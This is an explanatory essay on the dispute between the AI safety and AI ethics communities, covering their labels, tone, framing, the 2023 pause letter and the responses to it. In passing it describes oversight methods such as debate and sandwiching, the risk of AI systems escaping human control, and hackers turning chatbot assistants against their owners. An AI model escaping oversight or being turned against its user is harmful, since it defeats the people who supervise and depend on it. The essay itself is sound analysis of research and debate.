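# Tone and framing in the division between AI safety and AI ethics

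## Who are the two communities, and what separates tone from substance?

AI safety and AI ethics are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence can hurt people and what might prevent it. AI safety researchers worry mainly about losing control of very capable systems, about catastrophic misuse and about human extinction. AI ethics researchers worry mainly about harms that deployed systems already cause: discrimination, surveillance, poor working conditions, power collecting in a few companies. The names sound like synonyms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took them for synonyms until 2022, when he joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety and learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, finds the quip exaggerated but not baseless. (He is a mathematician who places himself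 mostly on the safety side.)

The two communities have argued in public since the early 2020s, and more loudly since March 2023, when an open letter asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful models. Both rudeness and real disagreement are common in these arguments, and people can easily mistake one for the other.

### AI safety

The worry behind AI safety predates the field. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more efficient, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. The modern version comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that an AI far more intelligent than people could wipe them out if its goals did not match theirs. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this philosophical concern into five engineering problems.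 *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists the five, which include scalable oversight.

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a person can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Suppose a model writes a program that nobody on the team can check. If the team rewards answers that look right, it may train the model to produce answers that merely look right. One proposed remedy is debate, in which the model defends its answer against attacks from a second system, often a copy of itself, and a human judges which side won. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also describe a test for such remedies called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that the model does better than a lay supervisor but worse than an expert. The lay supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert then grades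 the result. Researchers hope that a method that passes this test will still work when no expert exists.

Many of the people who work on these problems came through effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. The community has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its members publish at the large machine-learning conferences, and much of their newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) records early interest from leaders of the AI industry and from philanthropies devoted to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of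 humanity's prospects). AI companies also employ safety researchers directly. OpenAI, for example, employed Aaronson.

### AI ethics

AI ethics grew out of critical theory, research on algorithmic bias, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies make and use technology. It gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). Unlike AI safety, it has established conferences. The two main ones are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both of which *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) dates to 2018.

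A typical problem here is recourse. A bank's model refuses someone a loan, and she wants to know why and what she can do about it. Researchers have proposed giving her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to her application that would have reversed the decision. For example, the model would have approved her if her income had been £4,000 higher. This helps if she can earn that much more, but much less if the deciding factor was her age. It also leaves open whether the bank should have let a model decide at all.

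Both problems concern a person's power to check and correct a machine. Safety researchers picture an overseer supervising a system more intelligent than she is, while ethics researchers picture an applicant facing a bank's automated decision. Roytburg and Miller describe the contrast as control versus justice, which is a fair summary as long as it isn't taken to mean that either side is indifferent to the other's concern.

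The money behind AI ethics is harder to trace. Technology companies have paid for some of the work. Johnson (2026), for example, developed one of the methods in her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, during a year in an AI ethics department at Google. But Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report in *Views on AI aren't binary* that many in the field say they struggled for years to attract funding, and that employers punished some of them for raising concerns. They also report that some on the safety side dispute that ethics gets less funding than safety.

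### People who belong to both, or to neither

Many researchers do not fit neatly into one community. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to classify the researchers who wrote 6,442 conference papers, and 51% of those with at least two papers matched terms from both fields. A single stray keyword is enough to put a researcher in that group, so the figure probably overstates how many people work in both. Bo and colleagues asked the 93 researchers in their survey to choose among technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work, rather than between safety and ethics, because some disciplines fall outside both communities.

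Security professionals, regulators, open-source developers, and the "accelerationists" who want AI built faster also argue about AI risk, but belong to neither community. David Krueger, a long-time member of the safety community and a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, jokes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that the ethics people mistake the safety people for accelerationists, while the accelerationists mistake the safety people for ethicists.

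### Tone, framing, motive and substance

Tone is the manner in which someone makes a claim, which may be courteous, mocking, alarmed or contemptuous. Framing is the choice of what to emphasise, what to call it and whom to hold responsible. An imputed motive is a speaker's claim about why opponents say something, such as for profit, status or ideology. The speaker may impute a motive while replying to the opponents or instead of replying. Substance is what remains of a claim when someone rewrites it in neutral words.

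People can disagree in substance about facts, such as how likely AI systems are to escape human control, or about values, such as how to weigh the interests of future generations against those of people suffering now. People who agree on both can still disagree about policy, because they expect different effects from the same law.

In the examples below, a speaker starts with an invented claim, "There is a one in ten chance that AI systems will escape human control this century and kill most people," and changes one thing at a time.

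| What varies | The new sentence | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tone (alarmed) | "I can't sleep for thinking of it: a one in ten chance that AI systems escape our control this century and kill most people!" | The speaker's evident fear. The probability and the outcome stay the same. |
| Tone (contemptuous) | "As anyone who can read a graph knows, there is a one in ten chance that AI systems will escape human control this century and kill most people." | Doubters now hear an insult along with the claim. |
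| Framing | "A few companies are exposing everyone on Earth to a one in ten chance that AI systems escape control this century and kill most people." | The same number, with the companies as culprits. |
| Framing | "Engineers have yet to solve a control problem that carries a one in ten chance of AI systems killing most people this century." | The same number, with a technical puzzle and no culprit. |
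| Imputed motive | "People say one in ten because it brings in grants." | The number has gone unanswered. |
| Fact | "The chance is one in a million." | The probability. |
| Value | "Even at one in ten, the people whom AI systems harm today have the first claim on our help." | The priority, with the probability left alone. |
| Policy | "At one in ten, governments should ban the training of larger models." | A demand for action, which someone could reject while accepting the number. |

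The two changes of tone add no new claim about AI, but the changes of framing sometimes do. "Exposing everyone on Earth" implies that the companies are to blame, and a reader could deny that if they think rivalry between governments drives AI development. One way to check whether a framing adds a substantive claim is to write the implied claim down and see whether the other side objects to it.

Real exchanges combine tone and substance. Häggström quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker calling existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Her contempt is tone, but she is also making a factual claim, that the danger is imaginary, and more polite wording would not remove it.

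### Why the labels are in dispute

Even the names of the two communities are disputed. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists", but "near-term" and "long-term" caught on instead. Bristow and colleagues argue that calling discrimination a "near-term" issue can belittle the people who work on it, as if they were short-sighted, and wrongly suggests that discrimination will soon pass. They say "long-term" flatters those who claim it by implying that they see further, and may also be false, since a loss of control could do serious damage within a decade. Häggström wants to drop "long-term" because many experts now expect the critical breakthrough within years.

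The labels "near-term" and "long-term" also combine several questions. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates four of them: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their impacts lie, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme. The answers can differ within a single case. For example, an algorithm already in use might entrench inequality for generations, so a near-term system would have a long-term impact.

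Prunkl and Whittlestone also give an example of this confusion from a published dispute. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. As two other researchers pointed out in reply, Bostrom's argument never assumed that it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything, but never argued about that.

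"Ethics" and "safety" are no better as labels. Calling one side "ethics" wrongly implies that the other has none, since effective altruism and longtermism (roughly, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today) are positions in moral philosophy. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a person arrested because of a biased algorithm has no safety problem.

The scope of "AI safety" has changed more than once. Krueger recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015 to gain respectability, and broadened it to cover problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. The broader meaning became common enough that some of them needed a new term, "AI existential safety", for their original concern. Later, "AI safety" shifted back towards meaning extinction risk. Meanwhile, by Krueger's account, the Trump administration and parts of the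 technology industry tied "safety" to "wokeness", and some people switched to "AI security".

In November 2026 Mother Jones judged that a circle of nonprofits concerned mainly with existential risk had "near-monopolized" the term "AI safety." This is one magazine's judgment, but Krueger, an insider, also reports that the term is now shorthand for existential safety. Official usage remains broader. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that documents such as the *International AI Safety Report* use "safety" for the full spectrum of risks from advanced AI. Readers in late 2026 therefore have to check which sense a writer intends.

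How a field is defined helps determine whom governments consult as experts and which research gets priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that "AI safety" should cover any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. This definition would still leave out part of AI ethics. They concede that questions about power, legitimacy and justice for people harmed by AI do not fit naturally under harm reduction, and many AI ethics researchers consider those questions central to their field.

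### Three rival explanations

One explanation of the division is that tone separates people who largely agree. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) say it is a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. Bristow and colleagues find that both communities distrust technology companies' ethical promises, want regulation and support many of the same policies. They also think the media exaggerate the conflict. Neither work attributes the division to tone alone, so this explanation is an inference from the underlying agreement. If it is right, much of the dispute should disappear once people restate their claims in neutral words, and their views should turn out to be milder than their opponents suppose.

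Another possibility is that the two communities' beliefs and values really do differ and the tone only reflects this, in which case politeness would not end the disagreement. Johnson traces the quarrel to two theories of knowledge. Safety researchers tend to judge a system by what it does, so they test it and score the outputs. Ethics researchers tend to hold that meaning depends on social setting, so a score means little unless you know who uses the system and on whom. She calls it "simplistic" to attribute the divide to money and competition alone. Bristow and colleagues find common ground between the communities, but they also see a deep factual disagreement. Most people in AI safety think that uncontrollable AI agents will eventually be possible, while most in AI ethics think the chance in the foreseeable future is near zero.

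The remaining possible explanation is that institutions, money and status separate the two communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention and funding, and describe how each community polices who counts as doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics. Using co-authorship records, Roytburg and Miller call the split structural and "not merely rhetorical". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes an intellectual ecosystem that researchers worried about existential risk built for themselves outside academia. If this explanation is correct, researchers with similar views should still divide according to where they trained and who pays them, and a shared conference or grant would do more than an apology to bring the communities together.

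All three accounts could be partly true, and each could reinforce the others. Separate training can give people different beliefs, different beliefs can lead to contempt, and people who feel despised may avoid each other's conferences. A finding that the two communities seldom work together is therefore consistent with all three. To tell them apart, a study has to hold one factor constant, for instance by comparing responses to the same claim in different words, or people who share an employer but hold different beliefs.

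## How did the quarrel become public?

Long before the complaint made headlines, critics said that talk of superintelligent machines distracts people from real problems. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, called the subject "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2016), who quoted her in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that many people in AI had reacted badly to the subject.

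Some academics tried to calm the quarrel. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called the divide a mistake and gave each community a practical reason to read the other's work. People worried about the far future should care about today's policies and collaborations, because these could shape what happens later. People worried about privacy and bias could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. Both communities could accept these reasons without changing their minds about which danger is worse. *Bridging the gap*, a later proposal for cooperation on AI policy, still describes the gulf between the communities as "alleged".

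### Two articles in 2022

In August 2022, the journalist Kelsey Piper published an article in Vox, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022), which describes two camps that "sometimes stridently dislike each other". Piper reports that people in AI ethics think alignment researchers (those who try to make AI systems do what people want) ignore real problems and obsess over future ones that may never arrive.

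Piper thought the two camps were working on versions of one problem, in which people hand decisions to systems they don't fully understand and can't always audit. She compared AI with climate science, where researchers who study today's heat waves don't condemn colleagues who project the worst cases for the end of the century. But those climate researchers broadly agree about how the climate works. Many people in AI ethics doubt that the worst case for AI can happen at all, which gives them a reason to resent the attention it gets.

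Later that year, Timnit Gebru attacked effective altruism's influence on AI research in an essay for Wired, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. She blamed the movement for a race to build harmful systems. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused a demand to take her name off a paper about large language models. According to Time, she says that Google fired her, while Google says that she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

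This charge was more serious than the one in Piper's article, in which ethics researchers accused the safety community of neglecting harm. Gebru accused the community's main backers of helping to cause it. The scare quotes around "AI safety" in her title are framing, since they imply that the field doesn't deserve the name. But her accusation is a factual claim that someone could investigate by tracing which AI companies effective altruists funded and what those companies then built.

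Some effective altruists responded to this sort of criticism by offering friendship. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, written by one of them, calls AI ethics researchers natural allies and says that Gebru and her former colleague Margaret Mitchell deserve as much support as possible. It treats their "unfair dismissal" from Google as a warning about the power of a few technology firms, a worry the writer shared with Gebru. It then quotes a tweet in which Gebru, who saw effective altruism as part of the problem, refers to "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit".

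### The pause letter

The quarrel reached the front pages on 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. According to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several other nonprofits.

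The letter opens with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The signatories ask whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, to automate all the jobs, to develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, or to risk losing control of civilisation. They say that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. They want the labs to spend the pause writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and they want governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refuse.

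They also ask for measures that would outlast the pause, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks that help people tell real from synthetic media, auditing, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research. Much of this would have fit in a document by AI ethics researchers.

By 5 May FLI had counted 27,565 signatures. Elon Musk's got the most attention. Häggström and ÓhÉigeartaigh signed too, as did some people whose work is closer to ethics, such as Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, and Danielle Allen, who directed Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) notes that the heads of the biggest AI companies did not sign, and that Yudkowsky went much further than the letter that week, writing in Time that the dangers might require destroying "a rogue datacenter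 by airstrike".

FLI cited twelve works in a footnote to support its opening claim. The list is alphabetical and begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that had led to Gebru's exit from Google. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is second.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

Gebru was furious about the citation and wrote on Twitter, "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper." Her co-author Emily Bender, a linguist, called the letter a "hot mess" that was "just dripping with AI hype", as eNCA's *Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* reports. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a formal reply through DAIR (2023).

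The reply is less hostile to FLI's proposals than those tweets suggest. The four say that they agree with "a number of recommendations" in the letter, such as watermarking, and had proposed them in 2021. They also agree that unelected tech leaders shouldn't make the decisions, and that it is time to act. They don't mention another overlap, which is that FLI wanted legal liability for harm caused by AI and the four wanted to hold builders accountable for what their products put out. The four went beyond FLI in wanting the law to make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures.

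The four say that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow these good recommendations. They object especially to the phrases "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence". They argue that such language makes people think a sentient being is behind the text on the screen. In their view, people then trust a chatbot's answers too readily and blame the software for what its makers did, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

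In their reply, the four attribute harm to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They list exploited workers, "massive data theft", synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also name people who should have a say in what happens next: immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the outputs of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills.

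Different wording would have answered some of their objections but not others.

| In the pause letter | Objection in the reply | What a neutral rewrite would leave |
|---|---|---|
| "powerful digital minds" | The phrase inflates what the software can do and suggests that it is sentient. | FLI could have written "large language models". The two sides would still disagree about whether such models might escape control. |
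| "let machines flood our information channels" | Talk of this kind shifts responsibility from builders to their products. | Very little. FLI could have written "let companies flood", and it already wanted liability for harm. |
| No mention of exploited workers or stolen data | The letter ignores harms that are happening now. | An extra paragraph would fill the gap. The two sides would still disagree about which harms regulators should tackle first. |
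| "give society a chance to adapt" | People shouldn't have to adjust to whatever a privileged few decide to build. | A dispute about who should choose the direction of the technology. |
| "loss of control of our civilization" | The danger is hypothetical, and the "digital minds" behind it are imaginary. | The whole objection. This is a disagreement about facts. |

The charge that the letter ignores present harms is a little harsh. Propaganda was already a problem in 2023, and the letter raises it. But FLI framed it as a question about what people should allow in future, and a reader could finish the letter without learning that AI had already hurt anyone.

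The four also criticise FLI's motives. They call longtermism "a dangerous ideology" and say that FLI shares a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonise space. They describe academics who enjoy an "AI summer" as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Criticising motives is a bad argument against the claim that powerful AI is dangerous, because the claim's truth doesn't depend on who makes it. It is a better argument about the letter's omissions, and the four also use it that way, since they think longtermists' beliefs lead them to overlook present harms.

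Strangely, the best-known reply to the letter contains no judgment on whether a six-month pause, the letter's most famous demand, would be good or bad. The closest it comes is a remark that society has more to choose than "how fast to run".

### What answers the critics got

FLI published its FAQ on the same day as the reply. It answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to workers, weapons and environmental damage "deeply concerning", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. FLI said that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges".

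The four would have had less to object to if that paragraph had been in the letter. FLI addressed their complaint about emphasis almost at once, but it did not change its position on the factual dispute. It still assumed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at almost any task) was possible and would come sooner than many had expected. It did acknowledge that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this", and told readers who considered the idea hype that this was "OK".

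FLI's president, Max Tegmark, defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023): "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." But the sentence was about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", and Gebru and Bender refused to endorse it. They thought that language models carried profound risks without having any such intelligence.

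Mitchell told Reuters that the letter set priorities that would benefit FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whom FLI had also cited, agreed with parts of the letter. Her research concerned how existing AI could worsen existential risks such as climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said. Her view fits neither community's usual position, because she expected AI to contribute to catastrophe without expecting it to become superhuman.

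Musk's involvement intensified the argument about motives. Several headlines called the letter his, although Tegmark said that Musk had no part in drafting it and found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk wanted to slow a competitor. Reuters first reported that FLI got most of its money from the Musk Foundation, then issued a correction. The later version of Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* describes the foundation as "a major, not the primary donor". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it FLI's largest listed donor that year. The suspicion about motives had some basis, but Reuters' first report overstated it.

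### Critics who opposed the pause itself

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, had a more practical quarrel with FLI. They agreed that misinformation, lost work and safety were among the main risks of AI. Their AI Snake Oil article, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, argues that FLI had picked the wrong version of each.

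On misinformation, FLI worried about machines producing large amounts of propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that getting people to read propaganda had always been harder than writing it. They worried more about ordinary users trusting chatbots too much. For example, the technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they worried less about mass unemployment than about workers losing power to companies, and they pointed to workers who were paid less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT. On safety, they worried about hackers who could turn a chatbot-based assistant against its owner.

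Kapoor and Narayanan accused the Future of Life Institute (FLI) of criti-hype, criticism that repeats and so reinforces exaggerated claims about a technology's power. FLI had based its claim that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks partly on OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that a high score on an exam designed for humans is weak evidence of usefulness in a real job.

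Kapoor and Narayanan thought the pause was bad policy, so rewording the letter would not have won them over. They argued that a pause would do nothing about models companies had already deployed. They also objected that it treated AI like nuclear weapons, even though language models were far cheaper to build and some already ran on a laptop. Fear of powerful models, they said, would lead companies to restrict access to them, making it harder for outside researchers to find flaws. They wanted regulators to use product safety and consumer protection law instead. They contemptuously dismissed the opposing view as "fever dreams about AGI", but their case against the pause does not depend on that phrase.

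Other critics conceded more than their tone suggested. Bender agreed that AI labs might well be in an out-of-control race, but said that "no one has developed a 'digital mind'", as Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reports. Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, called public concern understandable and wanted to regulate the major companies. She worried that exaggerating the technology's abilities would distract people from more pressing problems, according to the AI Now Institute's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause* (2023).

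Some of the fighting was about who the signatories were. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed, spent much of one day arguing on Twitter. An academic accused him of taking part in a "silly distraction", and another user suggested that the signatories were "white men" with no interest in the harm that algorithms already did. Marcus replied, correctly, that he had repeatedly warned about biased systems.

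A calmer exchange took place in the comments under *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* on Daily Nous, a blog for philosophers. Andrew Sepielli worried that conscientious developers would heed the letter while reckless ones ignored it and perhaps took the lead. He added that there might be an easy answer and asked for links. Another commenter, who had already posted a sharper attack, praised Sepielli's "tone and diplomacy", said he regretted his own comment, and discussed the objection at length. This is only one blog thread and can't show how the whole field behaves, but it is a rare case in which someone says outright that another person's courtesy changed how he argued.

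Later that year, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an early version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, described the row over the letter as a sign of a "nascent, identity-based conflict". "Nascent" is doubtful, since Piper had described the two camps and their dislike of each other the summer before. "Identity-based" is more accurate, because people had begun to argue about what sort of person signs such a letter.

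The labs did not pause. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in California, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, this time including the heads of leading AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

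The statement avoided nearly all the wording that critics had disliked in the pause letter. It didn't mention digital minds, call for a pause or cite anyone's research. If wording had been the main problem, the reception should have been warmer.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) answered the May 2023 statement on extinction risk the day it was published. It argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology rather than from the technology itself, which resembles what Gebru and her co-authors had said about builders. But Seth Lazar, a philosopher, did not belong to a fixed camp of opponents. Daily Nous had listed him among the first signatories of the March pause letter, though that early list may be unreliable because pranksters had added false names, including Xi Jinping's. If he did sign, he supported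 a pause in March but rejected extinction as the reason for it in May.

In June the journal Nature took the critics' side in an editorial entitled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors repeated the distraction claim, arguing that talk of AI destroying humanity suited technology companies and got in the way of regulating harms that AI was already causing. The editorial gave the claim the backing of one of the world's best-known scientific journals, but it was an opinion piece and did not test the claim.

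Gizmodo described the signatories as "a bunch of millionaires wringing their hands" but conceded that the danger was "worth considering". It complained that the industry wants the public to think about extinction instead of existing problems, so its contempt was much more for the people issuing the warning than for the warning itself. In August, Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American against talk of extinction. They asked for policy that was based on solid research, including social science, and kept the focus on "not using this technology to hurt people".

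The wording may still have mattered, because the signatories changed along with the text. The critics were answering a nonprofit and many academics in March, but by May they were answering executives who warned about extinction while building the systems in question. Some of the anger in May was surely about that. By September, suspicion of motives extended to everyone, as in the title of Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023).

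### Autumn 2026

Bender was still making her objection three years later. In May 2026 she told the BBC that AI companies' warnings about their own products were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", and said the companies wanted to distract people from environmental destruction and exploited labour (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). She and her co-authors had also raised hype, distraction and labour in their 2023 reply, but their main target then was a longtermist nonprofit.

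That September, the warnings from inside the companies became much more dramatic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that he left before his equity vested, so he presumably gave up money. That makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, but it could still be wrong.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right". The heads of the leading companies had not signed a letter in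 March 2023 that asked them to slow down, but two of them, Amodei and Altman, were now saying something similar.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had changed too. In March 2026 the governor of Florida directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm, both aimed at dangerous AI companion apps. Critics had accused FLI of ignoring present harms, and it was now working on one with a state government.

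Bender and other critics also objected that autumn to who counted as an expert. She and her co-authors had made this complaint in their 2023 reply, writing that neither tech leaders nor academics with ties to Silicon Valley should settle the future of AI among themselves. They wanted immigrants, content moderators, artists and gig workers to have a say, whereas Amodei's proposals gave roles to outside evaluators, companies and governments.

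## What does each side object to in the other's language?

Much of the anger in these exchanges was about wording. Bristow and colleagues catalogued complaints from both communities. The catalogue describes caricatures that they don't endorse and that they advise readers in a hurry to skip. It shows the range of complaints but not how common each one is. They withheld some sources to protect individuals, so outsiders can't check every example.

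People in AI safety complain that critics ridicule them, call them fearmongers, compare their worries to a religion, and blame them for the beliefs of people they associate with. People in AI ethics complain that safety researchers call their concerns minor, ignore their expertise, and gloat over press coverage. Both communities also say that some of their members have suffered professionally for speaking up.

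Most of the complaints about language fall into four kinds.

| Kind | Aimed at AI safety | Aimed at AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt | A large language model is just "spicy autocorrect". | Gloating about how much media attention extinction gets. |
| Belittling comparison | Fears of rogue AI are "wishful worries" next to real suffering. | Work on biased algorithms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. |
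| Imputed motive | Elites fear extinction because no other harm from AI would reach them. | The distraction claim is really a fight over status. |
| Label that settles the question | "TESCREAL", "criti-hype", "doomer" | "Pet issues" |

### Which complaints contain an argument?

Contemptuous language is sometimes based on an argument. "Spicy autocorrect", for example, rests on the claim that a language model only picks likely next words and understands nothing. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, defends a version of that claim at length. She argues that people make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, even when a machine produced the text. Her best example is ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that followed simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it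 in private.

Someone in AI safety can answer that ELIZA shows people overrate fluent machines, but doesn't show how capable any particular machine is. To find that out, researchers have to give the machine tasks that require more than fluency. Gloating, however, contains no argument to answer. The two social media posts that Bristow and colleagues cite as evidence of gloating date from June 2023, soon after the statement on extinction.

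Contempt can also accompany a separate argument. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the risk of catastrophe from AI seriously, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and sent four arguments instead. In his reply, Alexander promised to address the arguments first and then move on to "directly impugning your honor".

One of Pinker's arguments was that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied that size has several dimensions too, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. He also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. A reader could cross out every insult in this part of the letter and lose none of the reasoning. (Pinker belongs to neither community, so this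 exchange is evidence about contempt in general and not about the feud.)

Belittling comparisons always contain an argument, because they rank one problem above another. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives two examples from 2023. Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the risks that Gebru and her co-authors described in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. He said that machines more intelligent than people were "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". When an interviewer asked Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

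Tegmark's remark is true, since extinction would end every problem, including the problem of controlling AI. But to justify ranking extinction first, he also needs to show that it is likely enough and that work on surveillance would get in the way of preventing it. Silva argues that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that racism against Black people, which served to justify slavery and colonialism, has been catastrophic by any fair definition.

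The other side makes the same kind of comparison. "Wishful worries" comes from a 2019 essay by David Brock on content moderation, where it means "problems that it would be nice to have", as opposed to "the actual agonies of the present". The phrase works as a criticism only if the worry is unreal, so a safety researcher can reply with evidence that it is real.

Claims about the other side's motives are harder to deal with. Bender wrote in 2023 that AI would probably not hurt elites until it had hurt "everyone else on the planet", which would explain why extinction is the danger they worry about. Steven Byrnes called the claim that extinction distracts from present harms "a thinly-disguised fight over group status/politics" in the title of an Effective Altruism Forum post that September. A sociologist could investigate both claims. But if a survey found that rich people fear extinction from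 AI more than poor people do, it would support Bender's explanation of the fear without changing the chance of extinction. Likewise, ethics researchers might want more status and also be right about the distraction.

According to Bristow and colleagues, critics in AI ethics say that the safety community consists largely of well-educated, affluent, secular white men, who may overlook harm to people unlike themselves. This is also a claim about why opponents think as they do, but it is more useful because it predicts particular omissions in what they write and fund, which anyone can look for.

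Nobody can answer a label until someone spells out the claims it implies. "Pet issues" suggests that only the people who raise the issues care about them. Bristow and colleagues withheld the source of the phrase, so readers can't tell whether the speaker gave a reason. Some critics object that "misalignment" is too gentle. If someone loses a job because of a biased system, the word makes the harm sound like a minor mechanical fault. It also hides a dispute about whose preferences a system should align with.

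Another disputed term is "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. People in both communities have called it subjective, alarmist and unscientific. One of these critics argued against it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who use the term gather.

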